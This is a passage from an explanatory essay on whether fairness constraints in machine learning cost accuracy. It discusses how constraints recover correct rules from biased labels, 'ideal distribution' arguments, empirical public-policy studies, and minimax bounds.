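A fairness constraint can sometimes recover the correct rule from biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) assumes that each of two groups has its own best rule, and that both rules accept the same share of their group and make random errors at the same rate. The groups therefore contain equal shares of qualified people. The training data are unlimited, but they omit some qualified members of the disadvantaged group or label them as unqualified.

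Suppose that group A makes up a quarter of applicants, that the best rules are wrong 10% of the time, and that the records list 60% of A's qualified applicants as unqualified. Of the people in A whom the best rule accepts, 90% are qualified, but only 36% are recorded as qualified. Ordinary training therefore produces a rule that rejects everyone in A.

Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, prevents this. The recording errors affect A's qualified applicants at random, so the best rules still have equal true positive rates in the biased data. A classifier that rejects everyone in A must now reject everyone in B too. That would add mistakes, because 76.5% of all the people the best rules accept are recorded as qualified. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rules if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and those rules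 are wrong less than a third of the time. This holds however many of the group's qualified members are missing or mislabelled, as long as some remain correctly labelled.

Equalized odds works when qualified people are missing from the data, but not when they are mislabelled as unqualified. When the best rules accept mislabelled applicants from group A, they look like false positives in the biased data, so the rules appear to violate the constraint.

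Demographic parity causes wrong decisions when qualified people are missing from one group's data. Suppose half of group A and half of group B are qualified, but half of A's qualified members have dropped out of the data. A perfect rule then accepts 50% of B but only 33% of the remaining members of A. Forcing these rates to match means accepting unqualified people or rejecting qualified ones.

Demographic parity works against mislabelling in Blum and Stangl's model, although they call it inadequate for this bias too. Changing a label does not change anyone's features, so the best rules still accept equal shares of both groups. In the example, parity also rules out rejecting A alone, and the same 76.5% makes it worse to reject everyone. When mislabelling is the only bias, demographic parity succeeds under the same condition as equal opportunity. This case is also the closest to the salary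 example, where everyone is in the data but the recorded outcomes are wrong.

Another remedy is to give A's recorded positives more weight until their share matches B's. The table shows which methods can recover the best rules, subject to limits on noise and group size:

| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both, with some unqualified people missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
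| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Mohit Sharma's *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the equal opportunity result to arbitrary distributions, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and robust. Like the simulations, this result depends on the underlying truth being fair. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal rates only for some settings, such as alleged crimes that groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest them at very different rates.

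### Ideal distributions

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct but that the features are less informative about one group. In their example, half of each group is qualified and exam scores have a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. (The paper misprints 2.5 as 1.5.)

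With these cut-offs, the exam fails 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. A cut-off of 2 for both groups equalizes these rates at 2.3%, but it passes 16% of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group. That group's overall error rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there are always "ideal" distributions for which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. If unqualified people in the disadvantaged group averaged 0 instead of 1, a cut-off of 2 would be best for both groups, with an error of 2.3% in each. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal data.

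The theorem is weak support for that conclusion. Many ideal distributions can fit the same data, as the paper acknowledges, and the existence of one is no evidence that the actual population resembles it. In regression, any predictor is optimal for an imaginary population whose average outcomes match its predictions. Since the labels in the example are correct, an employer who uses the fair cut-off actually hires more unqualified people. Better information would reduce this loss. For example, adding a second test on which the disadvantaged group's qualified members average 2 and its unqualified members average 1 lowers the fair rule's error in that group from 9.1% to 7.3%.

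Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define the ideal as a world in which group membership has no causal effect, direct or indirect, on the outcome. They adjust the data to approximate this world, and find in simulations and on US mortgage data that fairness then doesn't reduce predictive performance. The mortgage result shows that the adjustment removed the differences between groups, but it can't establish that those differences were errors. Leininger and colleagues describe equal base rates as a normative assumption.

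Their ideal world also removes differences that are recorded correctly. If past discrimination left a group with less wealth, its members may in fact repay loans less often. A lender that uses repayment rates from the ideal world will still lose money on defaults in the actual one, though one can argue that lenders or the state should bear that loss.

### Small losses on the recorded outcome

Some studies accept the recorded outcome and still find little conflict. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examine four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or projects:

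- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
- support for 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 school funding requests on the website DonorsChoose.

They set a separate threshold for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of those in need in each group, and tested the thresholds on later data. Without separate thresholds, the share reached was between 50% and 250% higher in one group than in the other. Separate thresholds reduced the disparities substantially and changed precision, the share of selected cases that were truly in need, by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme.

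Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the small number of places helps explain this. People just above and just below a high threshold are almost equally likely to need help. If a programme with 500 places replaces 50 people who have a 55% chance of needing help with 50 who have a 53% chance, it loses one correct selection on average, or 0.2 points of precision. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce or where the features predict much worse for one group. The four programmes also aimed at equal opportunity rather than demographic parity, which would have required equal selection rates even if one group had more people in need.

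A newer and much larger study concerns property tax. US counties tax homes on their assessed value, and assessments based on little data tend towards the average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26 million sales and counts assessments as fair if they are proportional to sale prices. Adding property features to a simple model significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Adding neighbourhood census data to existing assessments did so in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

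These gains come from new information rather than a constraint, and the starting models were far from the best possible. Whether accuracy and fairness conflict also depends on the fairness measure. Perfect predictions of sale prices would be perfectly fair to owners of cheap and expensive homes, but they would violate demographic parity wherever two groups own homes of different value. Correcting errors in home assessments can still make them less fair if some owners benefit more than others. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but most of the corrections benefit the rich.

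### When the recorded outcome is accurate

Suppose a hospital predicts blood pressure from patients' records, and correct measurements average 130 in group A and 134 in group B. Enforcing parity would add 2 to every prediction in A and subtract 2 from every prediction in B. A patient in B with an expected reading of 141 would get a prediction of 139 and might miss treatment that starts at 140. This loss of accuracy is real, and it harms a patient in the group with higher blood pressure.

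Parity is the wrong aim in this case, however much or little accuracy it sacrifices. Patients need predictions that are accurate for their own group, and equal error rates or protection of the worst-off group reflect that need better. Chzhen and Schreuder themselves note that exact parity is not always desirable. Poe and El Mestari (2023) go further and argue that the trade-off between accurate outcomes and similar group outcomes is an "independent, external constraint" that fairness research has misunderstood. Their argument holds when groups truly differ and the records are correct, but it does not show that a given set of records is correct. By contrast, Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that trade-off research often leaves its value judgements unstated, including the assumption that accuracy and fairness are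 inherently opposed.

More data of the same kind cannot show whether a recorded gap is real or comes from errors in the records. A company with a true gap of 4 thousand and accurate records can have the same data as a company with no true gap whose records are 2 thousand too high for one group and 2 thousand too low for the other. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a second measurement of the outcome or knowledge of how the records were made.

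Biased labels can also distort measures of fairness that depend on outcomes. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupts the labels for one group of face photographs. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels. The unfairness U of a given predictor avoids this problem because it depends only on the predictions.

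### What the minimax bound still says

Chzhen and Schreuder's lower bound applies to the distance from f*, the best prediction of the recorded outcome, so it holds whether or not the records are right. Every valid method must depart from f* by at least (1 − √α)²·U(f*). This departure is lost accuracy if the records are right, but if they are wrong, some or all of it may be an improvement.

The error from limited data is real in both cases. If people should have been paid according to f0*, the relevant score is the distance D from f0*. In the salary company example, least squares with parity imposed has a smaller D than plain least squares but a higher risk R.

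Part of the bound survives if the company can limit how wrong its records are. Let b be the root mean squared distance between f* and the correct predictions. By the triangle inequality, any predictor that meets the fairness limit has a root mean squared distance from the correct predictions of at least

(1 − √α)·√U(f*) − b

Under full parity in the salary company, √U(f*) is 2 thousand. If b is at most 0.5 thousand, parity causes a real error of at least 1.5 thousand. Squared, this is 2.25, the value in the salary table for a true gap of 3. If b could be 2 thousand or more, the bound does not guarantee a real loss.

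Biased records also affect what α means, because the limit α·U(f*) is a share of the recorded unfairness. With α = 1/4, the company may keep a gap of 2 thousand even if the true gap is zero.
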